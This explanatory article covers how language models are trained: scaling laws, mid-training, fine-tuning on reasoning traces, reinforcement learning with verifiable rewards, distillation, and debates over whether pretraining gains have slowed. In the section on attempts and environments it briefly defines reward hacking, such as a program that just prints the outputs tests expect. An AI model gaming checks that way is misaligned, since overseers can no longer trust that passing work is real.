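# Reasoning traces, tool use and code execution as training signals for language models

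## How a language model is trained

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers in the program until its probabilities fit a huge body of data. They then adjust the numbers further so that the program answers questions, writes code or carries out tasks. A training signal is any information used to determine which outputs training should make more or less likely. Until about 2024, the main signal was ordinary text, and models improved mainly because developers made them larger and trained them on more of it. Much of the improvement since then has come from using worked reasoning, the results of running code, and long stretches of work with tools such as search engines and command lines as training signals.

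### Tokens, parameters and loss

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A text has somewhat more tokens than words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) turned about 16 billion words of web text into 23 billion tokens. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that turn a passage into probabilities over that vocabulary.

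In training, the model reads a passage and, at each position, assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over all positions in a batch of passages. The negative logarithm is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and 0 for certainty. The training procedure then calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, moves them all slightly, and goes on to the next batch.

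*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a family of open models from a university in Abu Dhabi. The largest was trained for 450,000 such steps, with about 34 million tokens in each. Its loss averaged 0.98 at the end, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 0.38. The loss had been lower midway through training, at 0.88, but jumped when the team changed the mix of data, so a loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing what text it was measured on.

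Developers count the cost of all this in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations. Kaplan and colleagues derived a rule of thumb that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) treats as the common approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many operations. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

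*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters that the Allen Institute for AI pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The run took about 44 days, first on 512 graphics processors and then on 1,024. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only those. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 375 billion parameters but uses fewer than 24 billion for each token, so training it on 15.1 trillion tokens took only about twice as much computation as Olmo 3's run. The rule leaves out computation that grows with the length of the input, so it underestimates the total for very long documents.

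### The stages

Olmo 3 makes a convenient example, because its developers published the data and the intermediate models from every stage.

Pretraining comes first. Web pages made up 76% of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, text from academic PDFs 14% and code 7%, with mathematical web pages, papers and encyclopedias making up the rest. Nearly all of it is text that people wrote for other purposes. The K2 Team, however, generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining. Every token counts towards the loss. The model gains most of its knowledge and its command of language during this stage, which uses more than 90% of the compute for a base model like Olmo 3.

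Mid-training uses the same objective as pretraining but different data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that the term has no standard definition, and *OctoThinker* (2025) cites hearsay that it came from a mid-2024 OpenAI job description. Olmo 3's mid-training data was about a fifth synthetic mathematics, a fifth code, and 8% reasoning traces. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer.

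The developers made two runs of 100 billion tokens each and averaged the resulting models. Together, the runs used less than 4% as many tokens as pretraining. The score on a group of mathematics tests rose from 48.4 to 69.7, and on coding tests from 29.8 to 39.7. Part of the mathematics gain came from practice on similar problems, since some of the new data consisted of variations on the training problems of a benchmark in that group. Training on a further 100 billion tokens, many of them from long documents, then extended the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000.

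Developers can also choose which tokens to score. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), a recipe from the chipmaker NVIDIA, adds records of models working with tools at this stage, because pretraining data contain almost none. It excludes the tools' output from the loss, so the model is trained to issue commands but not to predict what the tools return. Scoring the output as well gave worse results later.

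These stages produce a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. All training after this point is called post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with complete responses. The loss is the same as before, except that it usually covers only the response. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on about 2.25 million examples, most of them mathematics and code problems with long reasoning traces written by other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. Afterwards, the model reasons at length before it answers.

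The developers next trained Olmo 3 with direct preference optimization, a stage that many recipes skip. This method scores the difference between two given texts. The developers paired responses to the same prompt, one from a strong model and one from a much weaker one, and trained Olmo 3 to favour the strong model's response.

Reinforcement learning is the last stage of this recipe. It uses about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. The prompts have no example responses to copy, so the model writes its own, and a verifier, a procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeded, scores them. For mathematics, the verifier compares the final answer with a reference answer, and for code it runs a set of tests. Chat has no such check, so a second language model scores each response between 0 and 1. Training uses these scores as rewards and makes responses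 with higher rewards more likely. When the reward comes from a verifier rather than human preference, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

On the 2025 problems of AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, the model scored 66.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 70.7% after the preference stage and 72.5% after reinforcement learning. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised the score to 78.1%. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only slightly, from 85.3% to 86.4%. The largest gain was on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, where the score rose from 34.4% before reinforcement learning to 68.1% at the end. That result probably overstates the method's benefit, because some of the constraints in the training prompts came from IFBench's own training set.

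The stages don't have to run in the usual order. For its largest model, the K2 Team ran reinforcement learning before supervised fine-tuning. It trained five separate specialist models in areas such as search and tool use, merged their parameters into one model, and then fine-tuned that model to repair weaknesses found in testing.

### One problem, two signals

In the textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert explains verifiable rewards using the problem of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, so the answer is 77.

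Suppose a training set contains a solution that adds the primes up to 19 one at a time: 2 + 3 = 5, then 5 + 5 = 10, and so on up to 58 + 19 = 77. Supervised fine-tuning scores the model on every token of that text. It raises the probability of "77" after "58 + 19 =", but also of each "then", each comma, and the choice to start from the smallest prime. Another solver might pair 11 with 19 and 13 with 17 to get 30 twice, then add 17, the sum of the smaller primes. This method is just as good, but imitating the first solution makes the model less likely to use it.

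Reinforcement learning needs only the question and the correct answer, 77. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and three of them end in 77. Those three earn a reward of 1, and the other five earn 0. The update makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, an attempt that reaches 77 by pairing the numbers earns the same reward as one that adds them in order.

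The drawback is a much less informative training signal. An Olmo 3 attempt averaged more than 10,000 tokens but received a single number as its reward, which doesn't separate the good steps from the bad ones. For example, an attempt might list the primes as 3, 5, 9, 11, 13, 17 and 19, leaving out 2 and 7 and wrongly including 9. Its total is still 77, the correct answer, so it earns the full reward. When all eight attempts fail or all succeed, there is no contrast to learn from, so Ettinger and colleagues discard the group. This training can therefore only start on problems that the model already solves sometimes.

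### Attempts, environments and scores

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. In the primes example, it is a few lines of text. For a task such as repairing a program, it also includes every command the model issued and every result that came back. An agent is a model that works in a loop, acting through tools, receiving the results and acting again. An environment consists of the task, the files, tools or simulated systems the agent acts on, and the check that scores the attempt. Researchers often call the model the policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next token or action. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for instance by writing a program that just prints the outputs the tests expect.

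Because a model's attempts differ from one another, its accuracy is a matter of chance, and researchers report two figures. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. Lambert, in *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, gives the usual estimate from n attempts of which c were correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a, so the fraction is the chance that all k attempts drawn are failures. With three successes in eight attempts, pass@1 is 0.375 and pass@4 is 1 − 5/70, or about 0.93. A model can look mediocre on one measure and nearly perfect on the other, and researchers disagree about which measure reinforcement learning improves.

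Drawing more attempts and writing longer traces both increase inference-time compute, the computation used to run a model after training. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a model with 32 billion parameters uses about 64 billion operations for each token it writes. A trace of 10,000 tokens takes about a thousand times as much computation as a ten-token answer.

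### From GPT-3 to tool-using agents

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was a base model with 175 billion parameters. To use it for a task, people wrote a few examples into the prompt, and the model continued the pattern. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT added reinforcement learning from human feedback. People ranked responses, a second model was trained to predict their rankings, and its predictions served as the reward. ChatGPT made a model trained this way available to the general public in November 2022. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and scored 86.4% on MMLU, a score that *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) puts near the level of human experts.

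Lambert traces the practice of rewarding language models for correct answers back to work such as the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) of 2022, and the name RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) to Tülu 3, a November 2024 project in which Lambert took part. OpenAI had already previewed o1 in September 2024, and it released the full model that December. o1 wrote long reasoning traces before answering and did markedly better at mathematics and coding than earlier models. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model with public weights. One variant, R1-Zero, was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without any supervised fine-tuning. Lambert thinks this kind of training succeeded when it did partly because methods had become more stable, and partly because base models before about 2024 were too weak for it to work.

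Developers moved quickly to training models to use tools. GLM-4.5, an open Chinese model from July 2025, was among the first whose developers focused on agents, and DeepSeek V3.2 combined reasoning with tool use in December 2025. By July 2026, developers were testing new flagships such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 mainly on long agent tasks and secondarily on question answering. The specialist models behind *K2-Horizon*, in November 2026, were trained in sandboxed computers, with search engines and with simulated users. By then the K2 Team was introducing records of agents at work during mid-training instead of waiting until post-training.

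## What more pretraining alone still buys

Reasoning models and agents start from a base model, so a developer with more chips has to decide how many to use for training a larger one. Researchers estimate the benefit with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many smaller training runs that predict the loss of a bigger one. The best-known law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced the Chinchilla model.

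### The Chinchilla law

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that extra compute should go mostly into a larger model. They estimated that ten times the compute called for a model about 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later tried three methods, and all three indicated that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on about four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

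One of the three methods gives a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It is above zero because the next word in a passage can't be predicted with certainty. The second term is the added loss from having a finite model, and the third is the added loss from having finite text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

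For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the two penalties come to 0.083 and 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.94. Increasing parameters and tokens by equal factors from there gives these predictions:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Gap above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 0.247 |
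| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 0.175 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 0.124 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 0.088 |

Under Chinchilla's 2022 scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining gap between a model's loss and the lowest loss the law allows. Starting from Chinchilla's compute, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.072 and the second by 0.051. The second uses ten times as much additional compute, so each FLOP lowers the loss by about a fourteenth as much. Together, the two increases raise the typical probability of the correct next token from about 0.144 to 0.163. The law predicts these diminishing returns, so a developer whose gains shrink at this rate has no reason to think it has failed.

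Later researchers have disputed the constants more than the shape. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) repeated the fit and got quite different values. In a version that keeps five outlying runs, the floor E is 1.89 and the data exponent β is 0.452. With those values, a hundred times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by 0.07 instead of 0.12. The original fit predicted a loss of 1.86 at ten times the compute, which is impossible under the new fit because it is below the floor. The new values are also rough, since the standard error on B is about five times B. The practical advice barely changes, though, going from 20 tokens per parameter in Chinchilla to about 26.

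Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the 2022 Chinchilla paper can be interpreted in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2%, but that the choice hardly affects the scaling law or the recommended ratio of training data to parameters. The same formula also fits diffusion language models, which refine a passage repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) estimates that the best allocation for these models uses 2.2 to 6.7 times as much training data as Chinchilla's.

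### Whether the law has broken

The claim that scaling was dead made headlines in late 2024, and people have used the phrase to mean three different things. Some mean that bigger training runs now end with a higher loss than scaling laws predict. Others mean that developers are no longer increasing the size of their runs as quickly. Still others mean that a given drop in loss no longer makes a model much more useful. Any one of these could be true without the others.

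There is hardly any public evidence that the scaling law has stopped holding. Testing it would require the losses from the largest training runs, which the companies running them don't publish. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in their own results, with small models giving different projections from larger ones. Extrapolating over many orders of magnitude was therefore always risky. They took the bend as a hint that the best model for a large compute budget might be even smaller than they had projected.

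The losses that open developers publish can't settle the question, because the floor, the lowest loss a scaling law predicts, depends on the text and the vocabulary, as any loss figure does. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) estimates a floor of about 1.87 for C4, a cleaned crawl of the web. The largest K2-Horizon model finished far below Chinchilla's estimated floor of 1.69, presumably because its training text was much more predictable. Predicting how low that model's loss should have been would require fitting the law again to the K2 Team's own data.

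### The pause in larger runs

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025, and its reception did more than any measurement to spread the idea that further pretraining had little left to offer. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written that autumn, reports that many people found the model disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times the pretraining compute of the one before, but Epoch estimates that GPT-5, released in summer 2025, used less than GPT-4.5. Outside observers also think that OpenAI built both o3 and GPT-5.1 on the base model behind GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

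The coding comparison is weak evidence about pretraining because the two models also differed in everything that came after it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4.5's loss matched the prediction. GPT-5 is better evidence, but it is evidence that OpenAI chose to use its compute elsewhere.

You attributes that decision to a shortage of chips. According to leaked data, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as good, so a run a hundred times larger would need around 800,000 of them for the same period. By You's estimate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOPs, the next step in the GPT series, would need at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and by one estimate 44% of its compute went to answering users. A hundredfold jump every two years would have required computing capacity to grow tenfold each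 year, which You calls unrealistic.

Developers also had a better use for their chips, because training models to reason gave comparable improvements, for a time, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that pretraining was on hold until the returns on reasoning fell to the same level. This seems the most plausible account of 2025. Developers had reason to postpone a larger base model even if its value hadn't fallen. Transformer also reports that Epoch's researchers warned that post-training could sustain its own growth in compute for little more than a year, after which large pretraining runs might look attractive again.

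Estimates of the compute used in the largest training runs are still guesswork. Some observers estimated that xAI used 10²⁷ FLOPs to train Grok 4 in 2025, while other estimates were closer to 10²⁶. Grok 4 wasn't clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 despite its scale, and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suggested that xAI had tried to "brute force" a result. You expected no new run of 10²⁷ FLOPs before 2027. In spring 2026, however, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic had used about that much to train Claude Mythos Preview, based on the company's overall supply of chips.

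Developers could also afford more chips. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026), the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026.

### When text runs short

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOPs would need 58 trillion tokens for a model of about 2.9 trillion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues projected 216 trillion tokens for a model of 10 trillion parameters. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on only 15.1 trillion tokens.

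The formula gives a rough estimate of how much a shortage of text raises the loss. Suppose a developer has a hundred times Chinchilla's compute but only the same 1.4 trillion tokens, and uses all the extra compute to train a larger model. The predicted loss is 1.87, compared with 1.81 if there were enough text, so nearly half of the gain disappears. With only 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss would stay above 1.85 however large the model was.

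The simplest remedy is to train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* reports that up to about four passes over the same text lower the loss almost as much as fresh text would, and that further passes help less and less. Developers were already repeating some sources: Chinchilla's training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times, though it used less than a seventh of the code collection. By this finding, four passes over 15 trillion distinct tokens could lower the loss about as much as one pass over nearly 60 trillion. That would be enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOPs but not for one ten times larger, which would need more than 180 trillion.

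Developers can also have models write new text, as the K2 Team did, or add images and video. Another approach is to learn more from each token. Better architectures, cleaner data and better optimisers change the constants in the law, which strongly affect the loss. If β rose from 0.28 to 0.30 with everything else unchanged, Chinchilla's predicted loss would fall to 1.87, about what ten times the compute would achieve. Hoffmann and colleagues urged later researchers to try to raise the exponents, and by You's account the large companies spend a lot of their compute on experiments with training recipes.

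### What a lower loss is worth

A drop of a few hundredths in loss can accompany a large gain in test scores. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss was only about 0.05 below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU and 10.7 points higher on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Some of that improvement may have come from a better optimiser, which DeepMind changed at the same time. A hundred times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by more than twice the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, but whether test scores would also improve depends on the test.

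Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a model with a given amount of pretraining compute can reach after good post-training. They gathered results for about 5,000 existing models and tested about 2,400 more, nearly all with public weights and dating from 2022 to 2026. At each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed. These estimates form an S-shaped curve that climbs with the logarithm of compute and then flattens. They then fitted the curve to older models and checked whether newer ones stayed under it.

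The old curve still described the next generation of models well on four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. On each of the four, the share of models scoring below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Two years of better post-training had barely raised the scores that models could reach on these tests with a given pretraining budget. But on competition mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the old curve.

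Zhang and colleagues also estimated that the best attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest problems of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, between the earliest and latest dates in the data. On MMLU-Pro it reached only 52%, well below what larger models scored. Base models, which have had no post-training, were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions. This fits the idea that a small model can learn to reason through a problem but lacks the capacity to store more facts, which limits its score on tests of knowledge.

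Despite the mathematics result, pretraining still appears to matter for that subject. When Zhang and colleagues sorted models by pretraining compute instead of size, recent progress on MATH came mainly from the models with the most compute. A small model can belong to that group if its developers train it for long enough. For example, training a model with 13 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, twice the compute used to train Chinchilla. A stronger base model also produces more correct attempts for later reinforcement learning to reward. The curves only describe training methods that people have tried, so a new way of storing or looking up facts could raise the limit on knowledge as well.

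The pace of progress over time supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and found that progress on three of them had sped up since 2023. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fit those three best, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, which allowed models five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although its record before reasoning models covered only about a year. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly test mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

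The evidence so far partly supports the claim that a drop in loss is worth less in practice. In mathematics and programming, developers have found faster ways to improve models than lowering the loss. They mostly haven't on tests of knowledge, where a larger base model is still the main way to raise scores.

### Anthropic's jump in 2026

Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, mainly because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model tracks progress with an index, built from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, that estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability on one scale. Anthropic fitted one line to its earlier models and another to its recent ones. The slope of the second line was 1.86 times that of the first with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times with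 the break at Opus 4.6.

The higher figure depends heavily on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so a different release date would have changed it considerably. The score is also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to test Mythos Preview properly. The distance from the old trend is easier to interpret. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was one point above the same line, within the error bars, according to Anthropic's system card for that model.

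Anthropic credits the jump to research advances by its staff. It interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI had given them no significant help, and it withheld the details as too sensitive. Outsiders have mostly suspected a bigger pretraining run. Greenblatt thought that more or better pretraining explained much of the jump, and leaked information described Mythos Preview as the first of a new tier above the Opus models. Both accounts could be true, since the undisclosed research may well have been about pretraining. Opus 4.7 is slight evidence for a larger run, which would have helped only the model it produced. A general improvement in method should have helped Opus 4.7 too, unless its developers had started from an older base model.

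Todd considered other explanations, including a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and a one-off increase in training compute. A fluke looked much less likely by November, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published the results of eleven weeks' work at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR judged Anthropic to be improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index the ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

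According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This doesn't show that larger training runs had stopped helping, since training compute could still have been growing at its old pace and contributing as before. METR guessed that AI doing research work accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

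In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) raises a serious objection to the 80% figure. Developers use compute to test ideas as well as to train the final model, and Tadepalli argues that a company will buy more of this research compute as its researchers become more productive. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With research compute fixed, doubling the pace of progress would take about 3.5 times as much research labour, human or AI. If both grow together, doubling each is enough. Once Tadepalli counts the growth in research compute, the share that AI labour explains drops below half.

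## Training on worked reasoning from people and other models

Developers can make a model better at mathematics and programming by training it on worked solutions, without a bigger pretraining run. The method predates reasoning models, but it became much more effective once models such as DeepSeek R1 could write hundreds of thousands of long solutions.

### Why writing out steps helps

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. A model with 60 layers therefore has about 60 stages in which one result can build on another. If the very next token has to be the answer, the model has only those stages to work it out. If the model writes intermediate steps first, they become part of its input, and later tokens can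 build on them.

Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, and a model has to say where each cup ends up. Each swap acts on the arrangement left by the previous one. If the model answers immediately, it has to track the whole shuffle within its layers, but writing down the arrangement after each swap lets it work out one swap at a time.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this argument precise by proving that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. Without those tokens, it can solve only problems that a circuit could solve in a fixed number of parallel stages, which is a much smaller class. They also trained transformers on tasks that seem to need sequential work, including a version of the cup problem and repeatedly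 squaring a number. A few layers were enough when the networks wrote a trace, but without one they needed many layers or failed.

The length of the trace matters too. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a trace adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds substantial power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input. These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with the right parameters, which training still has to find.

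### How developers build a set of traces

DeepSeek's procedure is typical. Its staff collected problems with checkable answers and had a partly trained version of R1 write several attempts at each. They kept the correct attempts, except those that mixed languages or were hard to read, and then added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the result was 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion in total. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain Olmo 3.

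People wrote very little of this material. They contributed mainly at an earlier stage, when DeepSeek needed a few thousand readable traces to start R1's training. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote many more in the same style, and people checked the results.

A model can also learn from its own traces. In the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR, 2022), a model used a handful of worked examples as a guide to write reasoning for a large set of questions. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the model on it and repeated the cycle. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked it to write reasoning that led there. This added questions to the training set that the model couldn't yet solve, but reasoning written towards a known answer can skip the search needed to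 find that answer. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites controlled work showing that such reasoning can make distillation worse even when the final answer is correct.

It is less clear that traces with wrong answers do any harm. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tried many ways of filtering answers and found that none did significantly better than keeping everything. This may be because failed attempts at hard problems still contain many sound steps, and discarding those attempts leaves the training set with easier problems. Stricter checking can also remove too much data. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) reports that models trained on traces hand-picked for sound reasoning did 5 to 11% worse than models trained on every trace with a correct answer.

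### Distillation compared with direct reinforcement learning

DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on its 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. In this process, called distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. The smallest student had 1.5 billion parameters and scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%. The distilled model also scored higher on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems (57.2% to 40.2%), and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (62.1% to 55.0%).

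This is probably because direct reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the small model finds by itself. R1 is about twenty times larger, and its traces contain methods that the small model might never have found. But the comparison leaves out the cost of training R1. It shows that a developer with a strong model should use it to train smaller ones, but not how to make the strong model.

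The gap also depends on the training recipe. Across four benchmarks, DeepSeek's distilled model averaged 71.6, while the one trained with reinforcement learning averaged 58.5. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares these figures with similar ones from the French company Mistral, where distillation led by only 60.7 to 58.9. Developers can also use both methods. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a model that began as DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter student and then went through reinforcement learning. It reached 79.7% on AIME 2024, almost the same as R1's 79.8%.

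### A thousand examples or a million

Two studies from early 2025 used far less data. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write a reasoning trace for each. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already answer. From the rest they drew 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. After training, they made the model reason for longer by replacing the marker that ended its reasoning with the word "Wait", which raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%.

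In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) cut the number of problems to 817, chosen from tens of millions. They kept problems that even R1 often failed to solve and picked the clearest and most carefully checked solutions. The table compares these studies with other ways of training Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

| Training | Worked examples | AIME 2024 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Alibaba's own | 0 | 26.7% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
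| None beyond Alibaba's own | 0 | 16.5% | Ye and colleagues |
| NuminaMath solutions | 100,000 | 6.5% | Ye and colleagues |
| Direct reinforcement learning | 0 | 47.0% | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| s1 traces, without "Wait" | 1,000 | 50.0% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| Early OpenThoughts traces | 114,000 | 50.2% | Ye and colleagues |
| LIMO traces | 817 | 57.1% | Ye and colleagues |
| R1 traces | 800,000 | 72.6% | *DeepSeek-R1* |
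| R1 traces, then reinforcement learning | 800,000 | 79.7% | *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* |

The first two rows show the same model, but the scores differ by ten points, probably because one team took a single attempt at each problem and the other averaged 16 attempts. Small differences between studies therefore mean little, especially since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

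Both teams concluded that the model had already learned to reason in pretraining and that a few good examples were enough to bring out this ability. The best evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who trained an older Qwen model of the same size on the same 817 examples and found that it scored only 10.0%. The newer model had seen much better mathematics and code in pretraining, so the examples seem to have worked by drawing on what it had already learned.

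Training on NuminaMath, a collection of competition problems with written solutions, made the model worse. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the reasoning. Length probably matters too, because many of the solutions are as brief as a textbook's, and a model that imitates them stops before it has worked through enough of the problem. In a separate test, they trained models on solutions of different quality to the same 500 problems. The best solutions, which explained each step and checked the results, led to AIME scores about 15 points higher than the worst.

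"Less is more" is still a misleading summary, because most of the effort went into finding the 817 examples by running strong reasoning models over a huge pool of problems. Muennighoff and colleagues also did not show that extra data is useless. Training on all 59,000 of their traces gave 53.3% on AIME, one problem better than training on the selected thousand, and the uncertainty range for the difference ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

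Guha and colleagues found that more data helps. They ran over 1,000 experiments, and in most of them they fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 examples and changed one step in how the dataset was built. Taking questions from the best one or two sources worked better than mixing sixteen. Choosing questions that a language model rated as hard, or answered at length, raised average scores by 4 to 6 points compared with choosing at random. Asking the teacher model for sixteen answers to each question worked about as well as finding new questions, which makes it easy to enlarge a dataset.

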